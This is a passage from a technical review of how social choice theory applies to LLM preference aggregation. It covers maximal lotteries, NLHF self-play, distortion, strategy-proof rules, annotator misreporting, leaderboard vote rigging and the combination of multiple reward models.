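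Randomising is harder to defend when the stakes are high. A user who wants to misuse the medicines answer can ask again. With independent draws, three attempts produce at least one full answer 97% of the time, so refusing 23% of the time protects almost nobody and turns away careful patients. The developer could draw once and give everyone the same response, which stops repeated attempts but leaves a safety policy to chance. Neither objection matters much for a poem or a question of taste. The theorems apply equally to both kinds of prompt, so the developer has to decide which prompts are suitable for a lottery.

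### Training a policy against itself

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced NLHF in 2023. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the first. Because it scores pairs instead of single responses, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival policy:

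maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's response preferred to π′'s response).

When individual rankings have no ties, each preference probability is one half plus half the margin per voter, so this game has the same equilibrium as the margin game. *Jackpot!* proves that this also holds when some annotators are indifferent, provided they choose at random.

Nobody can write out the payoff table for every possible text, so developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play. Gokul Swamy and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2024, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). As *Jackpot!* implements it, each round has three steps:

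1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
2. Score each one by the average probability that people prefer it to the others in the sample.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring responses more likely.

The score in step 2 is a Borda score that compares each response with the policy's own responses. As in the earlier sampling example, the half answer scores highest when the policy gives all three medicines responses equally often, the full answer when refusals are rare, and the refusal when full answers dominate. Each round can therefore change which response the next round favours. At the maximal lottery, all three score exactly 0.5, so no other mix of them scores higher against it.

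A policy updated toward the latest scores can circle this point without converging to it. The usual convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, so SPO returns a mixture of them. Keeping many copies of a large model is awkward, so a developer may prefer to use only the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Developers also add a KL penalty for each player, as in RLHF, and the game then has a unique equilibrium. The penalty can have a large effect. The table is for a reference model that gives the three medicines responses equally often, and β again sets the strength of the penalty.

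| Penalty | Full answer | Half answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| β = 0.01 | 70% | 10% | 19% |
| β = 0.1 | 52% | 34% | 14% |

At β = 0.1, the half answer gets more than four times the probability it has in the maximal lottery. The penalty has this much influence because preference probabilities differ by less than one, while differences in reward have no such limit. The penalty also keeps some probability on every response the reference model can produce, including those outside the Smith set, so the Smith guarantee is exact only without the penalty, though a small β leaves little probability outside the set.

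### Three colours and a small model

*Jackpot!* compares RLHF with SPO in a setting simple enough that the right answer is known. The model is prompted to name a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each invented population of voters, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one voter at random and recording which colour that voter prefers. They then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with each method.

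| Voters' rankings | RLHF's answer | SPO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red, green, blue; 3 blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 2 red, blue; 3 blue, red | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 1 red, green, blue; 1 green, blue, red; 1 blue, red, green | Green, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first row, three of the five voters put blue first, but red has 7 Borda points to blue's 6. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, makes RLHF switch from red to blue. In the third row, the voters' preferences form a perfect cycle and all three colours have equal Borda scores. RLHF still settled on one colour, because chance differences in the sample or in training were enough to break the tie. Training had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

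The first two rows confirm the theory for a real network. The third is weaker evidence for SPO than it looks, because the researchers increased a bonus for varied output in SPO's training and made 10% of every batch an even mixture of the three colours. Both changes push the policy towards producing each colour a third of the time, which is also the equilibrium when all the margins are equal. Testing SPO on a cycle with unequal margins, like the thirteen annotators', would show whether the policy finds the equilibrium or just stays varied.

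SPO also got its preference probabilities directly from the vote counts in the dataset, so the experiment skipped the preference model, where errors would enter in practice. Two conditions with a Condorcet winner can't establish IIA in general, although the paper suggests they do.

### Errors in the preference model

A real preference model only approximates what people prefer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study how much accuracy the guarantees need. They replace the payoff P with Ψ(P), where Ψ can be any function, including one that stands for the model's errors. The equilibrium picks every Condorcet winner if and only if

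- Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) whenever t is at least 1/2, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below 1/2.

The model therefore only has to predict correctly which response in each pair the majority prefers. For the solution to stay in the Smith set, a continuous Ψ must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that one response's gain relative to Ψ(1/2) equals the other's loss.

The second condition can fail when a model reads the two responses in order, because the probabilities it gives for the two orders may not add up to one. In the fifteen-annotator example, if the payoffs exaggerated every loss fourfold but left the wins unchanged, the first player's best strategy would be to always play D, even though D loses to every other option by one vote. The developer can make the condition hold again by running the model on both orders and averaging the results.

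The direction of a majority preference is hardest to estimate when the split is near 50%. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with 51% of the population preferring the winner in each case. The maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. If the model estimates 49% instead of 51% for C over A, A appears to be a Condorcet winner and the lottery gives it all the probability.

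A small estimation error that causes such a jump does not make the policy much easier to beat. If every estimated probability is within two percentage points of the truth, the lottery computed from the estimates still wins at least 48% of the time against any response. But the error can change which response the policy gives, and that matters a great deal to users when the close comparison is between a full answer and a refusal.

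Two payoffs that both satisfy the conditions can also produce different mixtures. Using log odds instead of probabilities changes the thirteen annotators' lottery to 73% full answers, 7% half answers and 20% refusals. Counting only which response wins each comparison, not the size of the majority, gives each response a probability of one third. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff can make the equilibrium match a chosen target policy in general, even if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. NLHF can keep a policy within the right set of responses, but the proportions depend on the choice of payoff.

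### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

A preference model that compares K responses pair by pair has to process about K² pairs. The General Preference Model (GPM) avoids this by turning each response into a list of numbers once, then comparing two responses with a formula that changes sign when they swap places. GPM can represent cycles, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed list length, there are some cycles for which it cannot also represent a response that beats every member. A game built from the model's preferences would then be missing a Condorcet winner that exists in the real ones.

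They therefore add an ordinary reward to the formula:

log odds(x over y) = reward(x) − reward(y) + cyclic term(x, y).

The reward difference gives a consistent ranking of the responses, and the cyclic term is the part of the preferences that no ranking can fit. For the thirteen annotators, each response's reward is the average of its log odds of being preferred to each of the three responses, with the comparison to itself counted as a tie.

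| Comparison | Log odds | Difference in reward | Cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.470 | −0.306 | 0.776 |
| B over C | 1.705 | 0.929 | 0.776 |
| C over A | 0.154 | −0.622 | 0.776 |

The rewards rank the responses B, A, C, as Borda does. The cyclic term for each of the three pairs is a third of the cycle sum of 2.329, and it reverses two of the comparisons.

On artificial data with a three-response cycle and a fourth response that beats all of them, the combined model learned faster and more accurately than GPM. The gains on real benchmarks are small. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks the best of several responses, the combined model scored 57.6% with Gemma 2B against 56.4% for the best alternative, and 71.0% against 70.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead with Llama on questions that have several correct answers, 74.5% against 73.5%.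 Scores on those questions rise in steps of about 0.98 points, which implies that there are about 102 questions and that the lead is one question. They also report that the cyclic numbers don't average zero, although the theory requires them to, so the cyclic part of the model probably captures some of the ranking too.

Their training method starts with the ranking and gradually brings in the cycle. With the setting they use, it multiplies the reward differences in round t by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. After three rounds on Gemma 2B preferences, the policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a GPT model judges the responses. Self-play with a Bradley–Terry model won 40.9%.

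That result is weak evidence of how the method handles cycles. The first round multiplies the cyclic term by zero, and the third multiplies it by only 0.42, while multiplying the reward differences by 1.58. With the thirteen annotators' numbers, the half answer beats the other two answers in all three rounds, so the policy would train towards the Borda winner throughout. The proof that the method approaches the true equilibrium requires many more rounds. A higher win rate on a benchmark also can't show whether a policy mixes its answers correctly when people's preferences form a cycle.

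### How much welfare a rule can lose

*Distortion* measures how much average utility a rule can lose by ignoring how strongly people feel. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the rule produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

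*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(η × (value of x − value of y)), where σ is the logistic function. With η at 10, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 almost always picks x, while a difference of 0.1 gives a 73% chance. Because choices are noisier when the values are closer, the noise carries information about how strongly users feel, and a higher η leaves less noise.

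Pairwise comparisons can reveal almost nothing about which response has the highest average value. Let η be 10. Suppose 9% of users value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91% value X at 0 and everything else at 0.02. X has an average value of 0.09, about five times that of any other response. But X wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the many weak preferences cancel the few strong ones. The other responses tie with each other, so among a hundred responses it is almost impossible to identify X from the data. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, every rule has a distortion of at least about η/2 in some case like this.

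Maximal lotteries match that limit, and the proof is short. Take any response x. Let v be a user's value for the lottery's response, u the same user's value for x, and k = σ(η) − 1/2. The shape of the logistic curve gives

P(user prefers the lottery's response to x) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) × v − k × u.

Nothing beats a maximal lottery, so the left side averages at least zero, and the average of u is at most η/(4k) times the average of v. When η is large, k is close to 1/2 and the factor η/(4k) is about η/2.

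| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF (maximal lotteries) | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF (Borda) | At least about η, at most of order η² | Grows at least exponentially with η |

Under a KL limit, distortion compares a method's policy with the best policy within the same distance of the reference model. NLHF keeps its guarantee because the proof requires only that no allowed policy beats the chosen one. RLHF lacks this property, and its distortion can be unbounded if the two responses in each comparison come from a correlated sample.

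This is the strongest theoretical argument for NLHF over RLHF, but it covers only the worst case. When η is 10, the best possible guarantee still allows a loss of 80%. Borda can do better in ordinary cases. For example, if the thirteen annotators value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, the half answer has an average value of 0.62 and the maximal lottery has 0.50. Values also can't go below zero, so a dangerous answer counts as no worse than a useless one.

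A developer can also avoid the limit by collecting more information. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that if preferences depend on a response's features in a simple enough way, a developer can learn from two comparisons per annotator how different types of people are distributed in the population. They could then optimise average welfare directly, or a measure that gives more weight to people who are badly off.

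## Annotators who misreport their preferences

The results so far assume that annotators report their true preferences, but an annotator who cares about the finished model may do better by lying. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other voters report.

### Three rules that reward lying

In the medicines example, six annotators rank the full answer (A) first, the half answer (B) second and the refusal (C) third. Five rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. B wins under Borda, although the six prefer A. They can help A against B by pretending to prefer C to B.

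| Number of the six who report A, C, B | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 | 9 | B |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 11 | A and B tie |
| 3 | 14 | 13 | 12 | A |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 13 | A |
| 5 | 14 | 11 | 14 | A and C tie |
| 6 | 14 | 10 | 15 | C |

Three of the six annotators can change the result in their favor by lying, but if all six lie, they get the response they like least. The same false labels work on a reward model, because unrestricted Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that ranking this way gives annotators a reason to misreport.

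Minimax, which picks the response whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest, chooses A when everyone is honest. If the five annotators who rank B, C, A all report C, B, A instead, C beats both A and B by 7 to 6. C is then the Condorcet winner, so minimax chooses it, and the five get a response they prefer to A. The same lie works under Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle.

A single annotator can manipulate the maximal lottery. As the previous section showed, if one of the six moves B to the top, the probability of A, their true favourite, rises. The probability of C, their least favourite, also falls from 23% to 9%.

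### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that examples like these are unavoidable. If a voting rule accepts every possible profile, always picks exactly one winner, and can elect at least three different alternatives, then either it is a dictatorship or a single voter can manipulate it on some profile.

Under Borda, one voter's misreport can be enough to change the winner. Suppose two of the six honestly rank A, C, B, so that A and B tie on 14 points. If the tie-break favours B, any one of the other four can make A win by falsely reporting A, C, B. If the tie-break favours A and only one of the six honestly ranks A, C, B, then B leads by 15 to 14, and any one of the other five can make A win with the same misreport.

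The original proofs relied on Arrow's theorem. Given a strategy-proof rule, one can build a collective ranking by taking each pair of options x and y, moving both to the top of everyone's ballot while keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which one wins. If the rule isn't a dictatorship, this ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions, which the theorem shows is impossible.

Dropping any of the theorem's conditions makes a strategy-proof rule possible. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the one you like less can only help it win. But this no longer holds when a developer combines many two-way comparisons into one ranking, as the Borda example shows.

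A developer can also draw one annotator at random and choose the alternative that annotator reports as their favourite, a rule called random dictatorship. A report matters only if the person who made it is drawn, so annotators have no reason to misreport their favourite. Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more alternatives and no restriction on preferences, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof lottery rules that always choose an alternative everyone ranks first when there is one.

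The remaining option is to restrict the preferences that voters can hold.

### Why nobody can game the median

Suppose again that the two dissenters rank C, B, A. Everyone's preferences are then single-peaked on the axis from full answer to refusal, and B is the median favourite.

The six who want A can't move the median towards it, because they already report the end of the axis. If one of them reported B or C, the median would stay where it is or move away from A. Likewise, anyone whose favourite is to the left of the median can move it only by reporting something to its right, which moves it further from what they want. The same is true in reverse for voters on the right, and a voter whose favourite is the median has nothing to gain.

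Groups can't manipulate the median to every member's benefit either. To shift it to the right, at least one member would have to move their report from at or left of the old median to the right of it, and that person would like the new result less.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that under a strategy-proof rule, honesty is the best strategy even for voters who are wrong about what others will do. Taking the mean is not strategy-proof. If a developer averages annotators' settings on a slider from 0 to 1, an annotator who wants 0.4 and expects a result of 0.6 should report 0.

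### Moulin's fixed votes

The median is one of a family of strategy-proof rules that Hervé Moulin described in 1980. To use one of these rules, the developer adds fixed votes, called *phantoms*, to the real ones and takes the median of them all. According to Narayanan's statement of Moulin's theorem, on a single-peaked domain with n voters, the rules with n − 1 phantoms are exactly those that are strategy-proof, treat all voters alike and choose an option whenever it is every voter's favourite.

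With thirteen annotators, the developer has twelve phantoms to place and can distribute them among three responses in 91 ways. Putting six at each end gives the ordinary median. If the developer puts three at the full answer and nine at the refusal, the full answer wins only if at least ten annotators favour it, and the model refuses unless at least ten in total favour the other two responses. A developer can therefore require a large majority for riskier behaviour without giving annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

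On a slider, the developer can also spread the phantoms evenly. If five of thirteen annotators report 1 and eight report 0, the ordinary median is 0. With phantoms at 1/13, 2/13 and so on up to 12/13, the result is 5/13, the share of annotators who reported 1. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this way.

All of these rules need an axis. Narayanan considers the case where the voters know the axis but the designer thinks any axis is possible. He shows that only the ordinary median then meets his conditions, one of which is that voters have no reason to lie about the axis.

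If the voters don't share an axis, even the ordinary median can reward misreporting. The two real dissenters rank C first, then A, then B, and B is still the median when they report honestly. If one of them claims to favour A, A gets seven votes and becomes the median. That annotator prefers A to B, so they get a better result by lying.

### Medians for several qualities

When responses differ in several qualities, a developer can take the median for each quality separately. This is strategy-proof if each annotator has an ideal level of every quality and judges a response by its squared distance from those levels, because this distance is a sum of separate terms, one for each quality.

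Taking the median for each quality separately can also produce a result that every annotator likes less than another response. Suppose three annotators judge responses on detail, warmth and humour, and each wants one unit of a different quality and none of the other two. Their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every median is zero and the developer chooses (0, 0, 0), which has a squared distance of 1 from each ideal. A response at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has a squared distance of only 2/3 from each, so all three prefer it. Stanford notes that voting on each issue separately usually isn't Pareto efficient.

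Strategy-proofness also fails when the qualities interact. Suppose an annotator wants a detailed answer to the medicines question only if it includes warnings. Their best vote on detail then depends on whether they expect the warnings to pass. Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that if ideals can be anywhere in the space and preferences can include even slight interactions of this kind, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships.

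### Strategy-proof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training. In its model, each of k annotators has a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and labels a fixed set of n comparisons. An honest annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights. A strategic annotator tries to increase their own reward from the final policy by labeling as if they had different weights. The developer wants the highest average reward.

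One of their examples has two annotators and two responses. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response X scores 1/2 on each feature, while Y scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

| First annotator's reported weights | Total reported reward of X | Total reported reward of Y | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail 1, warmth 0 (honest) | 1 | 3/4 | X |
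| Detail 1, warmth −1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Y |

The first annotator raises their reward from 1/2 to 3/4 by pretending to dislike warmth, which lowers the second annotator's reward from 1/2 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one liar among k annotators destroys almost all the achievable reward by claiming to care about a feature nobody values.

A strategy-proof method, under which no annotator can gain by misreporting, provably cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. With thirteen annotators, that is less than 8%, and collecting more data does not raise the limit.

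The proof turns an election into a training problem by giving each response its own feature. Each annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method would then be a strategy-proof voting rule, so it must either always pick the favourite of one annotator, the dictator, or choose from only two responses. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the method achieves an average value of about 1/k across the k annotators, while the dictator's second choice would have achieved almost 1. If the method can choose from only two responses, both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

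For policies that randomise, their example gives each annotator a different favourite and everyone the same second choice, which a random dictatorship never picks. This part of the proof has a gap, because it assumes that every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two responses. Drawing an annotator at random and then tossing a coin between their top two responses is also strategy-proof, and it picks the shared second choice half the time. If the shared choice is moved to third place, this rule never picks it either, so the example needs repair but the rule doesn't disprove the bound.

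### The median algorithm and its assumptions

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the lower bound by adding an assumption: the policy must be able to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, has four steps. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make an annotator's choices most probable.)

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately.
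2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst-case reward across these medians.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the best policy would raise every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one. This would settle each feature by a two-way majority vote, so lying would never help. But the developer has to estimate the weights, and an error can flip the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategy-proof. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, provided their comparisons cover all the ways the policy could change.

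The assumption that the policy can adjust features independently is hard to accept for the disputes that matter most. A fuller answer to the medicines question, for example, is both more helpful and riskier.

The paper also claims that with enough annotators and comparisons, the method approaches the policy with the highest average reward. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which it doesn't always do. Suppose 90% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 10% give it 1.9. The average is 0.1, so the best policy would raise the feature, but the median stays at −0.1 however many annotators there are. The lemma behind the claim holds for symmetric distributions but not for lopsided ones like this, in which a minority feels strongly.

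### Later work on strategic feedback

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the weighted sums but don't need the features to be independent. They treat a deployed model as making a long series of choices between two responses, and let annotators vote on each choice. This is strategy-proof because each vote has only two options. The model only has to reproduce the votes' combined effect on people's average reward, not the result of each vote.

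In a majority cycle, most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If these three choices are equally common, following the majority each time gives every annotator the same average reward as tossing a coin, because each annotator's gains and losses cancel around the cycle.

They also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes strategy-proof when annotators make no random errors and the deployed model faces the same comparisons as in training. This is consistent with the Borda example because their deployed model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, so an annotator who falsely prefers C to B gets C more often and B less often. In the earlier RLHF formula, this corresponds to a β of 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often. Developers often use a much smaller β, which concentrates the policy on the response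 with the highest reward, and annotators can then benefit again from lying to change that response.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available welfare when a few people care strongly and most people weakly want the opposite. They measure welfare relative to choosing at random, so a person's welfare can be negative. If rewards can't be negative, a random dictatorship that gives each of k people an equal chance of being picked guarantees at least 1/k of the best possible average reward. The loss was limited in their tests on four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. These tests measured how much welfare is lost by using a strategy-proof rule, not whether anyone had lied.

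Another approach is to use payments to encourage honesty. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts a method from auctions, in which each participant pays for the loss their report imposes on others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a way to weight workers over time so that honest ones gain more influence or pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

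Payments can also backfire when annotators disagree about values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions output agreement, which pays people for giving the same answer as someone else. Each of the two annotators who prefer the refusal to the half answer would match a randomly chosen colleague 1 time in 12 by answering honestly and 11 times in 12 by lying.

### Who has a reason to lie?

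Paid annotators usually have little reason to manipulate the model. Most won't plan their labels around the rule's details, don't know how others voted, and judge only a small part of the data. The Borda manipulation needs at least three people who know that B is ahead, and it fails if too many join in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists inattentive and ideologically motivated annotators alongside strategic ones. In ordinary paid work, carelessness and a wish to please the employer seem more likely than strategic voting, though the theoretical papers discussed here assume strategic behaviour rather than measure it.

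Misreporting is more plausible in public consultations, where participants care about the result and a campaign group can tell its supporters how to vote. Publishing the voting rule, as Mishra advises developers to do, would make this easier, which is a reason to prefer a median where people share an axis. This is an inference from the incentives rather than a finding about real consultations.

Leaderboards give companies a commercial motive to misreport preferences. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous responses is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the rankings in an offline simulation without bot protection or other defences. The researchers then worked with the site's developers on measures that, by their analysis, make an attack much more expensive.

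*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank in a simulation built on about 1.7 million past votes. The most efficient attacks also rigged comparisons that didn't involve the promoted model, since these affect its rivals' ratings. Both experiments show that an attack is possible, but they don't show that anyone has carried one out.

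A strategy-proof rule wouldn't stop these attacks. It removes a person's incentive to misreport a single vote, but someone who votes a thousand times can move even a median. Leaderboards also need login checks and limits on repeated voting.

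## Combining several reward models or stakeholder objectives

The voting rules discussed so far use only rankings, or counts of how many people prefer one response to another. Reward models produce numerical scores, which can be added. If a developer trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators or each objective, ranking responses by their total scores can never produce a cycle. But the totals are only meaningful if a point from one model is worth the same as a point from another, and training does not ensure this.

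### Three reward models that tie

Suppose three reward models score the answers to the medicines question, and each ranks the answers in the same order as one of the three groups among the thirteen annotators.

| Reward model | Full answer (A) | Half answer (B) | Refusal (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two of the three models prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and the three options' summed scores tie.

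If the developer multiplies the first model's scores by 1.1, that model's ranking stays the same, but the sums become 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, so A wins. If the developer multiplies by 0.9 instead, the sums are 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, and C wins. With β at 0.01 and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often, the ideal policy would produce the highest-scoring answer almost every time. A 10% change in one model's scale determines whether the chatbot answers in full or refuses.

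The developer could weight the models by the size of their groups, which have six, five and two members. The sums are then 14, 16 and 9, the same as the Borda points. This treats the gap between a first and a second choice as equally large for all thirteen annotators, an assumption nobody has checked.

### Why utilities don't escape Arrow's theorem

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains if people report utilities (numbers for how much they value each option) but nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's. Without such comparisons, the collective ranking must stay the same when anyone changes the unit or zero point of their own scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. No rule can meet both this requirement and Arrow's conditions, with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) restated to require that the collective order of x and y depend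 only on people's utilities for x and y.

Suppose someone gives x a utility of 2 and y a utility of 1. Multiplying both by 100 and subtracting 100 gives 100 and 0. Changing the unit and zero point in this way can turn any pair of utilities with x ahead into any other such pair. So if a rule's ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for those two options, and such changes don't affect it, it can depend only on which option each person prefers. That is the information in a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies.

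Including a third option, C, when comparing A and B would restore some information about strength of preference. If someone's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, then B lies halfway between A and C however the scale is shifted or stretched. But under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the ranking of A and B can't depend on C. A developer who wants strength of preference to count must either compare different people's utility scales or give up IIA.

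### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the collective ranking does too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking puts them level. It follows that

collective utility = constant + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

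where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed weight.

This follows because the collective ranking must rank two lotteries equally if each person's expected utility is the same in both. Collective utility therefore depends only on individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages each person's expected utility, and it must also average the collective utility. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant satisfies this for every mixture.

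The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling the first person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the collective ranking unchanged, so a weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities it multiplies. In the example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 produce a tie, and weights of 1.1, 1 and 1 select A. Both sets of weights meet Harsanyi's conditions, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how one group's gains compare with another's.

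Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the argument leaves out fairness. When A, B and C have the same sum, so does every mixture of them. But a policy that always gives the full answer leaves the second model with its lowest score every time, while an even mixture gives each model an average score of 1. Anyone who thinks the mixture is fairer has to reject the assumption that the collective ranking follows expected utility.

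### What a unit of reward measures

Bradley–Terry training fits the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the fit, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. Two reward models can also have different zero points on the same prompt.

The size of a difference in fitted reward reflects how consistent the labels are. Suppose two groups prefer A to B equally strongly, but careful annotators in one group choose A 95% of the time, while distracted annotators in the other choose it 73% of the time. The fitted differences are 2.9 and 1, so adding the rewards gives the careful group's preference almost three times as much weight. A trivial preference that everyone shares, such as one for correct spelling, can also produce a larger difference than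 a serious moral dispute.

Within each of the three groups among the thirteen annotators, everyone agrees on every pair, so no finite rewards fit that group's labels best. The scale of a reward model trained on one group's labels would depend on the penalty on large rewards or on when the developer stopped training.

### Five ways to combine the scores

A developer can respond to the problem of scale in several ways. The table shows the results of each rule for the three reward models, first with the original scores and then after two changes that preserve every model's ranking. The policy may mix responses, and there is no KL penalty.

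| Rule | What it assumes | Original scores | First model × 1.1 | Second model + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Gains are comparable | Tie | A | Tie |
| Normalised sum | Every model's range is worth the same | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Worst case | Levels are comparable | Even mixture | 30% A, 33% B, 36% C | 67% A, 33% C |
| Product (Nash welfare) | Each zero point is meaningful | Even mixture | Even mixture | 67% A, 33% C |
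| Vote (maximal lottery) | Nothing | Even mixture | Even mixture | Even mixture |

A *normalised sum* first rescales each model's scores, for example so its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. This removes the effect of the units, but the result now depends on which responses are compared. Suppose the three models score a fourth response, D, at −2, 0 and 0. No model scores D above any other response, but adding it doubles the first model's range and so halves that model's normalised differences between A, B and C. The normalised sums become 1.5 for A, 1.75 for B and 2 for C, so C, the refusal, wins because D was added.

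The *worst-case* rule maximises the lowest average score that any model gives the policy. A developer might want this if each model represents a group that the policy shouldn't neglect. Under this rule, inflating a model's scores reduces its influence on the policy. Multiplying the first model's scores by 1.1 raises its average score, so the policy gives that model's top-scoring response less often.

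*Nash welfare* multiplies the average scores. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two responses have equal sums, but the first has the larger product (2 × 2 = 4, against 3 × 1 = 3). Multiplying one model's scores by 1.1 multiplies every product by 1.1, so the best policy stays the same.

However, both the worst-case rule and Nash welfare depend on the reward models' zero points, which Bradley–Terry training does not determine. If 1 is added to all the second model's scores, that model fits the comparisons just as well, but under either rule the policy stops giving B, which the second model scores highest, altogether.

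In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for the weighted sum. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and require that the combined ranking of responses be the same for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons equally well. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that scores each response using only the types' rewards for that response must then be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes Nash welfare and using the lowest reward across types. They consider the plain average the natural choice because any other weights would count people unequally.

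The proof assumes that the same reward difference produces the same choice probabilities for every type. This makes the scales comparable, but only as measures of how consistently each type chooses. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the rewards of other responses. A developer could measure every score relative to the current model's usual answer and then apply Nash welfare. The zero point would no longer be arbitrary, but the developer would have to justify using that answer as the baseline.

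Voting among the reward models avoids the need to compare their scales. But it uses only the order in which each model ranks the responses, so an extremely low score from a safety model counts no more than a slightly low score from a style model. If three models rank three responses and the majority preferences form a cycle, any rule that treats all models equally and all responses equally must return a tie or an even mixture of the three responses.

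Knowing that preferences are single-peaked isn't enough to decide whether to combine them by voting or by adding. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of user judge summaries.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

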